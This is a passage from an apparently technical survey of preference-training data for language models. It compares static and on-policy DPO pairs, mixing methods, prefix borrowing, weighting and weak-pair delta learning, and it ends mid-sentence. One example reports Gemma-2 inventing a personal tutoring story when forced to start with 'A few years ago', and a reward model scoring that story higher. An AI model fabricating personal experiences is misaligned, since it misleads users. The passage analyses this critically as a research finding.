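The checkpoint's win rate on AlpacaEval works at least as well. Using the model's own samples when its length-controlled win rate is above 15%, and static pairs otherwise, is the right choice in 23 cases. This rule is even right for Zephyr after an on-policy round, when its win rate was 13.70%. The 15% cutoff was chosen in hindsight, whereas Sun and colleagues' cutoff follows from their theory, but any cutoff from 9% to 17% is right in at least 22 cases.

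So the boundary score may do little more than separate strong models from weak ones. Its practical advantages over the benchmark are that it doesn't need GPT-4 as a judge and can in principle change with the static dataset. But Sun and colleagues scored every checkpoint against the same dataset, so their results can't show whether the score does change with the dataset.

### Zephyr after training on its own samples

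Zephyr is the only model for which the better data source changed between checkpoints trained with DPO, so it is the most demanding test of the score. After an on-policy round, its score of 0.58 predicted that its own samples would work better than static pairs, but the static pairs worked better.

Sun and colleagues attribute this miss to the lower quality of Zephyr's samples. In a separate comparison judged by GPT-4 Turbo, those samples had a length-controlled win rate of 46% against the static data. That would put Zephyr in the injection stage, which would match the result.

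But the two figures may be compatible, because the measurements differ in more than the judge. The GPT-4 comparison corrected for length and used only the chosen static responses, as did the assessment of Llama-3's samples. If Zephyr won 46% of comparisons with chosen responses and 70% with rejected ones, its boundary score would still be 0.58.

This suggests that comparing the model with the chosen responses alone might work better, which would fit the finding in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the chosen response matters most. Testing this would require applying the GPT-4 comparison to every checkpoint. Using it only where the original score failed can account for those failures, but it can't show that the new measure predicts better than the original.

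PairRM may also have overrated Zephyr's responses. Training a model on its own samples reinforces whatever the judge scores highly in them, including superficial habits. Qwen2.5's results hint faintly at the same problem. After an on-policy round, its boundary score rose from 0.35 to 0.38 while its AlpacaEval win rate fell by about half a point, a drop small enough to be noise.

### The score can't see the loss

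The other miss was Llama-3 trained with SLiC-HF. Its score of 0.66 after a static round indicated that it should train on its own samples next, but doing so more than halved its win rate, a fall of 16.22 points. (The paper reports a fall of 11.93 points, measured from the original model rather than from the start of the round.) Another static round would have lowered the win rate by only 0.70 points.

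With DPO, Llama-3 had the same score after a static round, but training on its own samples then produced a large gain. Sun and colleagues suggest that the difference between the losses may explain this. The boundary score depends only on the responses and the judge, so it can't be used to predict when a training method is about to become unstable.

### Changing the judge or the dataset

A model's stage is relative to the static dataset, so changing the dataset can change the score. The original Zephyr might well score above one half against responses from Alpaca-7B alone, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct would almost certainly score far below one half against responses from a leading 2026 model. Most current models would probably beat UltraFeedback's answers from 2023, so a high score against that dataset is now weak evidence of whether newer static pairs would help.

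The judge matters as much as the dataset. *RewardBench* (2024) tests judges on pairs in which one response is known to be better, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. PairRM chose correctly in 90.2% of ordinary chat pairs, but in only 52.2% of harder chat pairs, 49.0% of reasoning pairs and 40.1% of safety pairs.

An unreliable judge moves the boundary score towards 0.5. If a model's response is actually better in 20% of comparisons, a judge that is right 90% of the time gives it a score of 0.26, while one that is right 52% of the time gives it 0.49. A slight bias toward one writer's style could then move the score across the boundary. Phi-2's score of 0.23 shows that PairRM could tell the two sources apart on UltraFeedback's prompts. For mathematics or safety training, the test would need a different judge.

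Sun and colleagues accept that a weak or biased judge may give the wrong answer about human preferences, but maintain that the decision will still be optimal for aligning the model with that judge's preferences. Their experiments don't test this, because they used PairRM to set the boundary and GPT-4 Turbo to measure the results. Grading the final models with PairRM as well would show whether the prediction for Zephyr was wrong or the two judges disagreed.

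### What a stronger test would need

Qwen2.5 and Pythia were reasonable additional models to start testing the score on, but both were weak enough that static pairs were the obvious choice. Further tests should include several checkpoints that score between 0.45 and 0.60, where the choice is difficult. Repeated training runs would show which results are larger than chance variation.

The cutoff should come from data. Researchers could use some of the models to fit a curve that predicts one source's lead over the other from the boundary score, then test its predictions on the rest. A curve that crossed zero near 0.5 for several datasets would support the theory. If it crossed at 0.4 for one dataset and 0.7 for another, developers would need to calibrate the test for each dataset, making it much less appealing. A second judge should score the same responses, and the predictions should beat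 those of simple alternatives such as the AlpacaEval cutoff. Another alternative is implicit preference strength, which is computed from the model's own probabilities.

The most informative experiment would change the static dataset while keeping the checkpoint fixed. Llama-3-8B-Instruct could be trained once on pairs from much stronger models and once on its own samples. Its starting AlpacaEval win rate would be the same in both cases, so the benchmark rule would favor its own samples. But the boundary score against the stronger responses would fall below one half, which would favor the static pairs.

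## Experiments by type of task and with mixed data

The boundary score averages over every kind of prompt and then picks one source for the next round. But a model might learn mathematics better from its own samples and creative writing better from other models' answers, and developers can also train on a mix of the two. Li and Khashabi tested both task differences and mixed data in *SimpleMix* (ICML 2025).

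### Tasks with and without a right answer

They expected fresh samples to help most with tasks that have a right answer. In an earlier comparison, PPO, which learns from the model's own samples, had gained most on school mathematics and performed about as well as DPO on general tasks. Tang and colleagues had also found only a small gap between online and offline training on Chatbot Arena, where people ask all sorts of questions.

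To test this, Li and Khashabi kept the model, the loss and the number of pairs the same and changed only the source of the responses. The static pairs came from UltraFeedback. For the on-policy pairs, the starting model answered the same 60,000 or so prompts before training, at a temperature of 0.7. Skywork-Reward, a reward model with 27 billion parameters, scored these responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones for each prompt became the chosen and rejected responses.

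The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to sort AlpacaEval 2.0's 805 instructions into 16 categories and compared length-controlled win rates in four of them. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a July 2024 successor to the Llama-3 model used in the two-round experiments.

| Type of instruction | On-policy win rate minus static win rate |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | +5.72 |
| Coding | +7.02 |
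| Creative writing | −2.85 |
| Personal recommendations | −3.29 |

One possible reason is that a request for a story has many good answers, and a single model's samples may cover only a few of them. In mathematics, a model can learn a lot from the contrast between its own correct and incorrect attempts.

Answer length alone can't explain why on-policy training helps more with mathematics and coding, even though these tasks may need longer answers. Li and Khashabi grouped the answers by length and compared the win rates within each group. On-policy training did not pull ahead as the answers got longer, in either the objective or the open-ended tasks.

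Chance is harder to rule out, because the 805 instructions are split among sixteen categories, an average of 50 each. With 50 instructions, the standard error of a win rate near 28% is about 6 points, as large as most of the differences in the table. AlpacaEval's judge also chooses between answers without checking whether the mathematics is correct or the code runs.

Benchmarks with known answers give only weak support. Li and Khashabi ran eight others, none of which tests programming or focuses on mathematics. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, on-policy training scored 1.1 points higher than static training for Llama-3.1 and 1.0 points lower for their second model, the SFT version of Tülu 3.

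*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) reports scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DPO on UltraFeedback lowered the score of a fine-tuned Mistral-7B from 38.9 to 30.2, while DPO on data that included the model's own samples lowered it to 32.2. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.8 to 74.7 with UltraFeedback and to 75.1 with data that included its own samples. Both models' scores fell less when the data included their own samples, as expected, but that data also contained answers from GPT-4 Turbo.

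### Half of each

Li and Khashabi's second experiment used their method SimpleMix, which draws from the static dataset and the model's own samples with equal probability and then runs ordinary DPO. They define the mixture as the union of the two datasets, so both responses in a pair presumably come from the same source. Every method trained on the same number of pairs, so SimpleMix needed half as many fresh samples as pure on-policy training.

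They compared it with two more complicated ways of combining data. HyPO applies DPO to static pairs and uses fresh samples only to limit the model's drift. DPO-Mix-P samples from blends of the current model and the SFT model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. HelpSteer2 is a second static dataset, whose responses come mostly from Nvidia's models.

| Training data or method | Tülu 3 SFT, UltraFeedback | Tülu 3 SFT, HelpSteer2 | Llama-3.1, UltraFeedback | Llama-3.1, HelpSteer2 |
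|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.52 | 8.52 | 24.36 | 24.36 |
| Static | 14.23 | 14.74 | 27.87 | 24.81 |
| On-policy | 15.17 | 15.26 | 27.28 | 25.09 |
| HyPO | 18.11 | 18.19 | 27.91 | 27.15 |
| DPO-Mix-P | 17.25 | 17.75 | 27.79 | 27.11 |
| Half of each | 20.64 | 21.11 | 29.41 | 29.12 |

The simple mixture came first in all four columns. Li and Khashabi report in their abstract that its average lead over the two single sources is 6.03 points, but that figure matches the Tülu model alone. The average lead is 3.0 points for Llama-3.1 and 4.5 points over all four columns. Likewise, the reported lead of 3.05 points over HyPO and DPO-Mix-P is the Tülu average, and the average for both models is 2.4. With Llama-3.1 on UltraFeedback, the mixture led static data by only 1.5 points, about one standard error.

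On UltraFeedback, the Tülu model gained 12.1 points from mixed data, almost as much as its gains from static data (5.7) and on-policy data (6.7) combined, even though the mixture contained only half as many pairs from each source. The two sources may teach the model different things, or the first 30,000 pairs from either source may produce nearly all of its gain. Training on half of one dataset alone would distinguish between these explanations.

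The Tülu model also lost about 5 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after training on either source of UltraFeedback pairs alone, but almost nothing after training on the mixture. Mixing may have prevented the loss, but the loss did not occur with HelpSteer2, so it may come from the particular runs.

### Ratio, variety and filtering

Li and Khashabi also varied the proportions of static and on-policy pairs while keeping the total fixed. An even split gave the highest win rate for both models. This result fits poorly with the two-stage explanation, which implies that the weaker Tülu model should need a larger share of static pairs than Llama-3.1.

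They then asked whether the static pairs help just by adding variety. If so, a model could supply the variety itself. They had Llama-3.1 write four responses to each prompt, either sampling at higher temperatures or repeatedly asking it for an answer unlike its previous ones.

| Source of responses | Length-controlled win rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for different answers | 21.41 | −10.75 |
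| Temperature 1 | 26.94 | −9.44 |
| Temperature 2 | 26.77 | −10.56 |
| Temperature 3 | 26.18 | −10.77 |
| Half static, half on-policy | 29.41 | −3.39 |

None of these methods helped, and the requests for different answers left the model worse than before training. The rewards suggest that the methods failed because forcing a model to vary its answers lowered their quality. UltraFeedback's responses, by contrast, differ because capable models with different training wrote them. Variety alone is therefore not enough. The result doesn't refute Sun and colleagues' claim that weak models need diverse data, because they would probably place Llama-3.1 in the later stage.

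Filtering the static data gave a similar result. Li and Khashabi kept between 10% and 50% of UltraFeedback's pairs, using one of four criteria: the highest total reward, the largest gap in reward, the least similar responses, or the highest probability under the model being trained. Selecting by total reward worked best at every size except 50%. Mixing the top 40% by reward with an equal number of on-policy pairs performed better than the unfiltered mixture.

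Selecting the pairs that most resembled the model's own output worked less well. This may not count against the idea that data should match the model, because the researchers summed the tokens' log-probabilities instead of averaging them, which favours short responses.

### Conflicting results for Llama

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 3.5 points from static pairs and 2.9 from its own samples. Sun and colleagues had found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained three times as much from its own samples as from static pairs. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a third result, also for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but with static responses from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much stronger model than most of those that generated UltraFeedback's responses.

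| | Sun and colleagues | Li and Khashabi | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Static responses | UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-72B |
| Judge | PairRM | Skywork-Reward | ArmoRM |
| Win rate before training | 24.59 | 24.36 | 22.6 |
| After static pairs | 27.73 | 27.87 | 46.9 |
| After on-policy pairs | 34.04 | 27.28 | 48.1 |

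The first two studies had almost identical results with UltraFeedback. Zhou and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on it and got a win rate of 28.2%. The model's own samples, however, produced a win rate nearly 7 points higher in Sun and colleagues' experiment than in Li and Khashabi's. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, because when Zhou and colleagues repeated their DPO runs with five random seeds, the win rates had standard deviations of only 0.5 to 1.2 points.

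The judge may be responsible, since its labels determine what a model learns from its own samples. Skywork-Reward gave worse results than PairRM despite being larger and more accurate on RewardBench, but accuracy on that benchmark is an imperfect guide to how useful a judge's labels are for training. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had two judges score responses to the same instructions. Skywork-Reward scored 94.3 on RewardBench and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 84.0, yet the model trained on the Llama judge's labels did 1.4 points better on average. That difference is too small to explain a 7-point gap, and the test used the Tülu model.

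How researchers collect and label a model's own samples can also matter a great deal. Sun and colleagues drew two responses per prompt, while Wang and colleagues drew five and kept the best and worst. With five samples and a different judge, the same Llama-3 model reached 48.1 instead of 34.04 in one round. Wang and colleagues found that Gemma-2 also did better with more samples per prompt, up to about five. Li and Khashabi likewise kept the best and worst of a set of samples, which should have helped their on-policy runs if the set was larger than two.

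The two studies also used different values of $\beta$, 0.01 in Sun and colleagues' runs and 0.1 in Li and Khashabi's. Because the static results are so similar, the larger value could explain the gap only if it restrained on-policy training much more than static training. Li and Khashabi included 0.01 in an early search over settings but report results only for 0.1.

Finally, Meta trained Llama 3.1 later and with a different recipe, so it may have had less to learn from its own samples. Nobody has tested any of these four causes in isolation. Training both Llama versions on their own samples, with each judge and each value of $\beta$, would take only eight runs.

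In the third result, static data with responses from Qwen2.5-72B raised Llama-3's win rate by 24.3 points, and Llama-3's own samples raised it by 25.5. The threefold advantage of fresh samples therefore came partly from comparing them with UltraFeedback's older answers.

### Pairing a model's own response with an outside one

SimpleMix puts both kinds of pair into one dataset. He and colleagues instead combined the sources within each pair. For every instruction, they collected four responses from the Tülu 3 SFT model and four from a pool of other open models, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored each one from 0 to 9. They then built pairs in several ways:

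- **Pure static:** both responses come from other models.
- **Pure on-policy:** both come from the Tülu model.
- **Low mix:** the pairs come from a set of one Tülu response and four outside ones.
- **Mid mix:** one Tülu response is paired with each of the four outside ones.

The mid mix did best, beating pure static data by 1.38 points and pure on-policy data by 2.56 on average over six benchmarks of chat, reasoning, mathematics and coding. All the datasets had the same distribution of score gaps within pairs, so stronger contrast can't explain the result, at least as far as the judge's scores measure contrast. The datasets could still have differed in overall quality.

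These figures also imply that static pairs beat pairs sampled from the Tülu model by 1.18 points, while Li and Khashabi found the model's own samples slightly better on AlpacaEval. Both gaps are small, and He and colleagues took their outside responses from newer models than UltraFeedback did, which may be enough to explain the opposite results.

In the mid mix, either response could be the chosen one. He and his colleagues also tried taking all the chosen responses from one source and all the rejected ones from the other. The scores below are averages over three of the benchmarks.

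| Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 16.87 |
| Either source can win | 29.39 |
| Chosen from the Tülu model, rejected from others | 23.37 |
| Chosen from others, rejected from the Tülu model | 15.88 |

In the last row, the strong model's answers are rewarded and the weak model's own are penalised. This is an obvious recipe, but it left the model slightly worse than before training. If the model's own response always loses, DPO can reduce the loss by making everything in the model's usual style less likely, regardless of quality. Curci and colleagues' work on pairs with two fixed writers suggests a similar shortcut. Part of the damage may also come from the score gaps, because He and colleagues chose high-scoring winners and low-scoring losers for these two datasets and had found that very large gaps hurt training.

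Wang and colleagues used the same method but dropped every pair in which the outside response had the lower reward, so that the labels matched the judge's scores. This still gave worse results than training on the model's own samples alone.

Mixing matters less once the data are good in other ways. He et al. added their improvements one at a time to a set of 14,000 pairs. After they selected pairs with moderate score gaps and high overall scores, combining the two sources raised the average only from 43.96 to 44.61.

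### Two early results from 2024

Developers were already combining the sources before these experiments. The *Tulu 3* technical report (2024) includes data ablations, which are tests that change one ingredient of the training data at a time. Lambert recalls this work as support for adding the model's own responses. Later researchers cite it in opposite ways. He and colleagues list it among studies that show the value of on-policy samples, while Li and Khashabi list it among those that found little or no benefit. Li and Khashabi may have a different comparison in mind, because elsewhere they cite the report for finding little difference between PPO and DPO.

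Zhou and colleagues tried to get some of the benefit of fresh samples without generating any. Their method, WPO, multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by a weight for each response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}} = -\,w(y_c)\,w(y_r)\,\log\sigma(m), \qquad w(y) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v)^2}\right)$$

$\pi_\theta(y_t)$ is the probability of the response's token at position $t$, given everything before it, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The sum over the vocabulary in the denominator is the average probability of a token sampled from the model. A typical response from the model therefore has a weight near 1, and an unlikely response has a lower weight. If both responses in a pair have a weight of 0.6, the pair counts about a third as much as a pair of typical responses from the model.

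On UltraFeedback, the weights raised the win rate from 20.6 to 24.4 for the fine-tuned Mistral-7B and from 28.2 to 33.8 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Adding real samples helped much more, with plain DPO reaching 37.9 and 44.2 when each prompt had five responses from the model and one from GPT-4 Turbo. These scores probably overstate the improvement, because GPT-4 Turbo labelled these pairs and is also AlpacaEval's judge and baseline.

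Zhou and colleagues also compared purely static with purely on-policy data, using WPO. Static data worked slightly better for Mistral, while on-policy data worked better for Llama-3. They suggested that Mistral's own samples were too poor to learn from. A year later, Sun and colleagues reported a similar pattern as their main finding, using a very similar pair of models, but with a much larger gap for Mistral.

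### Borrowing the first few words

Wang and colleagues combined the sources inside a single response. In their method, InCo-DPO, a stronger model writes the first few tokens of an answer and the model being trained writes the rest:

1. Qwen2.5-72B begins an answer to the prompt, and the method keeps its first two, four or eight tokens.
2. The model being trained continues from there until the answer is complete.
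3. After five such answers, a reward model picks the best and worst as the training pair.

The idea is that a good opening leads to a good answer, while most of the text stays in the model's own words. For Gemma-2-9B, the average reward was 0.147 for its own responses, 0.151 for Qwen's and 0.150 for the combined responses, so a few tokens from Qwen closed most of the gap. Wang and colleagues used the weight from WPO to measure how natural each response was for the model. Qwen's responses had a weight of 0.54, while the combined ones had 0.90, close to the 0.91 of Gemma-2's own. Sampling at a slightly lower temperature helped keep this figure high.

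| Training pairs | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Gemma-2-9B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 21.2 | 47.9 | 41.1 |
| Static (Qwen2.5-72B) | 46.9 | 35.1 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
| On-policy | 48.1 | 35.2 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| InCo-DPO | 50.6 | 37.9 | 71.9 | 60.8 |

InCo-DPO scored 2.5 to 4 points higher than training with on-policy data on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts also judged by GPT-4 Turbo. With HelpSteer2's prompts, its lead on AlpacaEval grew to 7.3 points. Some of the lead may come from tuning, because Wang and colleagues searched for good learning rates and prefix lengths for their own method but used another paper's recommended settings for the on-policy runs.

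A higher reward also doesn't always mean a better answer. One prompt asked the model to describe a time it had a positive impact on someone's life. With no required opening, Gemma-2 replied that it was a language model without personal experiences, which the reward model scored at 0.08. When the answer had to begin with "A few years ago", Gemma-2 invented a story about tutoring a girl at a community centre, which scored 0.23. Training on such pairs would teach the model to invent personal experiences.

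Qwen's responses, used as the static data, had higher average rewards than Llama-3's or Gemma-2's own, so a boundary test with the same reward model would probably have favored static data for both. But both models did slightly better with on-policy data. Although Wang and colleagues didn't run the boundary test, and Llama-3's 1.2-point gain over static data is within the margin of error, these results suggest that a model's own samples can be more useful than higher-reward samples from another model.

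The fine-tuned Mistral-7B, which is closely related to Zephyr's starting point, instead improved significantly more with pairs written entirely by Qwen2.5-72B than with its own samples. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, pairs written entirely by Llama-3 had worked no better for Zephyr than Zephyr's own. So a weak model can benefit from a single outside model's responses if that model is strong enough or if the best and worst of five responses differ enough. Using responses from many models may still help, but it doesn't seem essential.

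### Mixing or switching

If an even mixture works for both weak and strong models, developers may not need to find out which stage a model is in. None of these studies compares a mixture with a switch from static to on-policy data. Sun and colleagues used one data source per round, while Li and Khashabi, He and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues each collected their data once and trained for a single round.

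Zephyr reached 33.28 after a static round and an on-policy round. Zhou and colleagues' Mistral model started from a similar score and reached 37.9 after one round on data that combined both sources. This comparison across studies is only weak evidence that a switch isn't necessary to reach that level, and it is unfair because GPT-4 Turbo had several roles in the second experiment.

The Tülu 3 SFT model raises a further doubt about stages. Like the original Zephyr, it had no earlier preference training and a win rate of about 8%. Zephyr gained more than twice as much from UltraFeedback as from its own samples, but the Tülu model gained slightly more from its own samples. A developer who chose static data for the Tülu model because it was weak would have gotten a slightly smaller gain, and the mixture would have produced a larger gain than either source alone.

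However, mixing within a single round means that all the model's own samples come from the starting checkpoint, before training has improved it. Zephyr's large second-round gain came from samples generated after a static round. A fair test would train Zephyr for two rounds under each of two plans. One plan would use static pairs and then on-policy pairs, and the other would use half of each in both rounds, with new samples for the second. Both plans would need the same number of pairs and of fresh responses, so that only the order differed. If the mixture did as well, developers could skip the boundary test.

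## Experiments on what makes a fixed dataset work

Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained about 3 points from UltraFeedback in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, and 24 points from Qwen2.5-72B's responses in the one by Wang and colleagues. Both datasets were static, and the gains differ enough that the choice of static dataset can determine whether fresh samples give better results.

### Better chosen responses or worse rejected ones

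*What Matters in Data for DPO?* reports experiments that varied the chosen and rejected responses separately. The researchers started from the Tülu 3 SFT model and 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, with five responses to each. They ranked each prompt's responses by Skywork-Reward score, then built datasets from different combinations of ranks.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Length-controlled win rate |
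|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 12.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |

Improving the chosen response raised the win rate by up to 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one moved it by at most 2.9. Each score is an average of three runs. The effect was much weaker on some other benchmarks. Going from low-quality to the best chosen responses added only 1.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

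Improving the chosen response while the rejected one stays the same also widens the reward gap between them. To separate the two effects, the researchers built datasets with identical chosen responses and different rejected ones. Widening the average gap from 1.34 to 4.51 reward points raised the win rate by only 0.8 points. When the gap stayed almost constant and the chosen responses improved, the win rate rose from 24.3 to 33.0.

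The researchers then added rejected responses sampled from the model itself. A 10% share of on-policy data raised the win rate from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. A 20% share did no better. The 4.9-point gain is larger than any they got by changing the quality of the rejected responses, so the source of a rejected response may matter more than its quality.

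### What DPO learns from the two sides

The same paper derives the model that DPO would produce with unlimited data. Let $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ be the distributions that supply the chosen and rejected responses, and assume that the two responses in a pair are independent. Response $a$ then appears as the chosen one and $b$ as the rejected one with probability $\pi_c(a)\,\pi_r(b)$, and the reverse happens with probability $\pi_c(b)\,\pi_r(a)$. The DPO loss is lowest when $\sigma(m)$ matches the share of these pairs in which $a$ is the chosen response, which requires

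$$m = \log\frac{\pi_c(a)}{\pi_r(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_c(b)}{\pi_r(b)}$$

The margin $m$ is also $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' shifts from the reference model. Equating the two expressions gives

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y|x)}{\pi_r(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

DPO therefore favours responses that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected. Suppose one response is twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected, and another is equally common in both. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO multiplies the first response's probability relative to the second's by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000.

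The researchers infer that the quality of the chosen responses limits how good the trained model can get. Their formula supports this when $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, because the trained model then reproduces $\pi_c$. But at the usual smaller values of $\beta$, the model can go well beyond the chosen responses.

### When online DPO becomes supervised fine-tuning

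*What Matters in Data for DPO?* also proves that one form of online DPO is almost the same as supervised fine-tuning when $\beta$ is small. In this form, the chosen responses stay fixed throughout training, and the current model writes the rejected ones.

A small $\beta$ keeps the margins near zero, so every pair has a weight of about one half. The average update then points in the direction

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y_c}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c|x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y_r\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r|x)\big]\Big)$$

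The second average is zero. Each response contributes its probability times the gradient of its log-probability, which equals the gradient of the probability. The probabilities sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero. The first average remains. It is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, accompanied by a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model.

In a test on UltraFeedback, this form of online DPO had a win rate of 37.6, compared with 35.8 for supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses. The two methods' scores on the four other benchmarks differed by less than a point.

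The proof doesn't apply to the usual online DPO, in which the model writes both responses and a judge rejects the worse one. Those rejected responses are worse than the model's typical samples, so the second average is no longer zero. The weights also move away from one half during training, and in the worked example with $\beta = 0.1$, the weight fell to 0.12.

The cancellation also requires new rejected responses throughout training. If they all come from the starting model, they stop being typical of the model as it changes, and DPO keeps lowering the probability of responses the model used to give. This may partly explain why He and colleagues got a worse model when they always used an outside answer as the chosen response and the Tülu model's own answer as the rejected one.

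### Weak answers that improve a stronger model

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that a preference pair can improve a model even when both responses are no better than what the model already writes. The chosen response only has to be better than the rejected one in some useful way, and this difference in quality is the "delta".

They first tried the idea on the number of bold headings in a response, which is easy to count. Before training, responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had an average of 5.9.

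| Training | Bold headings per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO preferring one response with 3 to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning moved the model towards the number of headings in the examples. DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the two responses in each pair, and went far beyond either response, until nearly every word was a heading. The result supports the hypothesis, but also shows how much DPO can exaggerate a small difference.

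Geng and colleagues again used the Tülu 3 SFT model for their main experiment. A small model and an even smaller one from the same family each answered every prompt in Tülu 3's preference data. The researchers did not use a judge; they always labelled the larger model's answer as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected.

| Training pairs | Average over 11 benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
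| None | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B over Qwen2.5-0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B over Llama-3.2-1B | 61.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B over Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| Tülu 3's own preference data | 63.0 | 32.8 |

Training on the best weak pairs worked as well as training on Tülu 3's own data, which included answers from models with 70 billion parameters or more and GPT-4o labels that cost about $10,000. Qwen2.5-3B, which wrote the chosen responses in the weak pairs, averages 57.5, six points below the model trained on them.

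However, Qwen2.5-3B is weak only on average. It scores 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, about twice the Tülu model's 31.2, so the Tülu model could have learned some mathematics from it simply because it was the better model at mathematics. The Llama pairs give cleaner evidence, because Llama-3.2-3B scores 75.7 on GSM8K, just below the Tülu model's 76.0, yet training on its answers raised the Tülu model's score to 81.5.

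Geng and colleagues also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models. The gains grew with the difference in quality until that difference reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings, in which the 72-billion-parameter model's answers were preferred to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model, made the trained model worse. During this training, both responses in a pair became less probable, so the model may have been unlearning good answers. Tang and colleagues' pairs from fully trained online models had also helped very little.

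### Why two bad teachers can help

Geng and colleagues give a mathematical explanation of how this could work, using a simple classifier instead of a language model. Each classifier is a high-dimensional vector, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that vector and the correct one. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine of that angle, so a perfect classifier has $\alpha = 1$.

Take a student with $\alpha_0 = 0.8$ and two teachers with $\alpha_c = 0.3$ and $\alpha_r = 0.1$. Both teachers are much worse than the student. Training pushes the student towards the first teacher and away from the second, along the difference between their arrows. That difference has a component of $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$ in the correct direction. The student can improve if

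$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, E$$

where $E$ measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. The left side is $0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.072$. If the errors point in random directions, the right side is typically about 0.07 in 100 dimensions and 0.007 in 10,000. With enough dimensions, the useful part nearly always wins, provided that training stops before the student absorbs too many of the teachers' errors.

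Real models' errors aren't random in this way. Language models train on much of the same text, so they may share mistakes. Any given pair of models also differs consistently in style, and DPO can amplify that difference along with the difference in quality.

### Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI applied the method on a large scale to its open Olmo 3 models, using the pairs of Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B responses mentioned earlier. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter development version of the reasoning model averaged 70.3 before training on this data. Supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B's responses lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

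The same responses therefore hurt the model when it was trained to imitate them but helped when they were used as one side of a preference pair. Qwen3-32B averages 83.2 on these benchmarks, so this isn't a test of weak teachers.

For the chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, the developers combined about 125,000 of these pairs with as many judged pairs from a large pool of models. Their first judged dataset worked no better than the one for the previous Olmo. They suspected that nearly all the models in the pool were so good that the responses in a pair differed little in quality. Results improved when they added weaker models and always used the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one.

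| Training pairs | Average over nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Judged pairs, first version | 55.4 |
| Judged pairs with weaker rejected responses | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 57.6 |
| Both kinds together | 60.4 |

*Olmo 3* concludes that the two kinds of pair complement each other. About 70% of the combined dataset's lead over the Qwen pairs alone comes from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. On the other eight benchmarks, the lead averages about one point.

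Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposing the Delta* that weak pairs also work for mathematical reasoning. Pairs from two small models improved Nemotron-8B about as much as pairs of correct and incorrect solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model. Taking the chosen responses from stronger models made little further difference in mathematics but improved results in science and coding.

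In one experiment, they paired Nemotron-4B's solutions in four ways, including preferring wrong answers to right ones. All four datasets raised the mathematics score, from 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. This is hard to explain by any useful difference in quality, so some of the gain in experiments like these may have little to do with which response is labelled as chosen.

### Learning the writer's style

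Curci and colleagues, who warned that the writers' styles can reveal the label, also calculated how well a single feature, such as bullet points, would predict it. Suppose the feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen responses and $p_r$ of the rejected ones. If only one response in a pair has the feature, the prediction is that it is the chosen one. If both or neither have it, the prediction is a random guess.

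The guess is right whenever only the chosen response has bullet points, and half the time when there is a tie. If the two models write independently,

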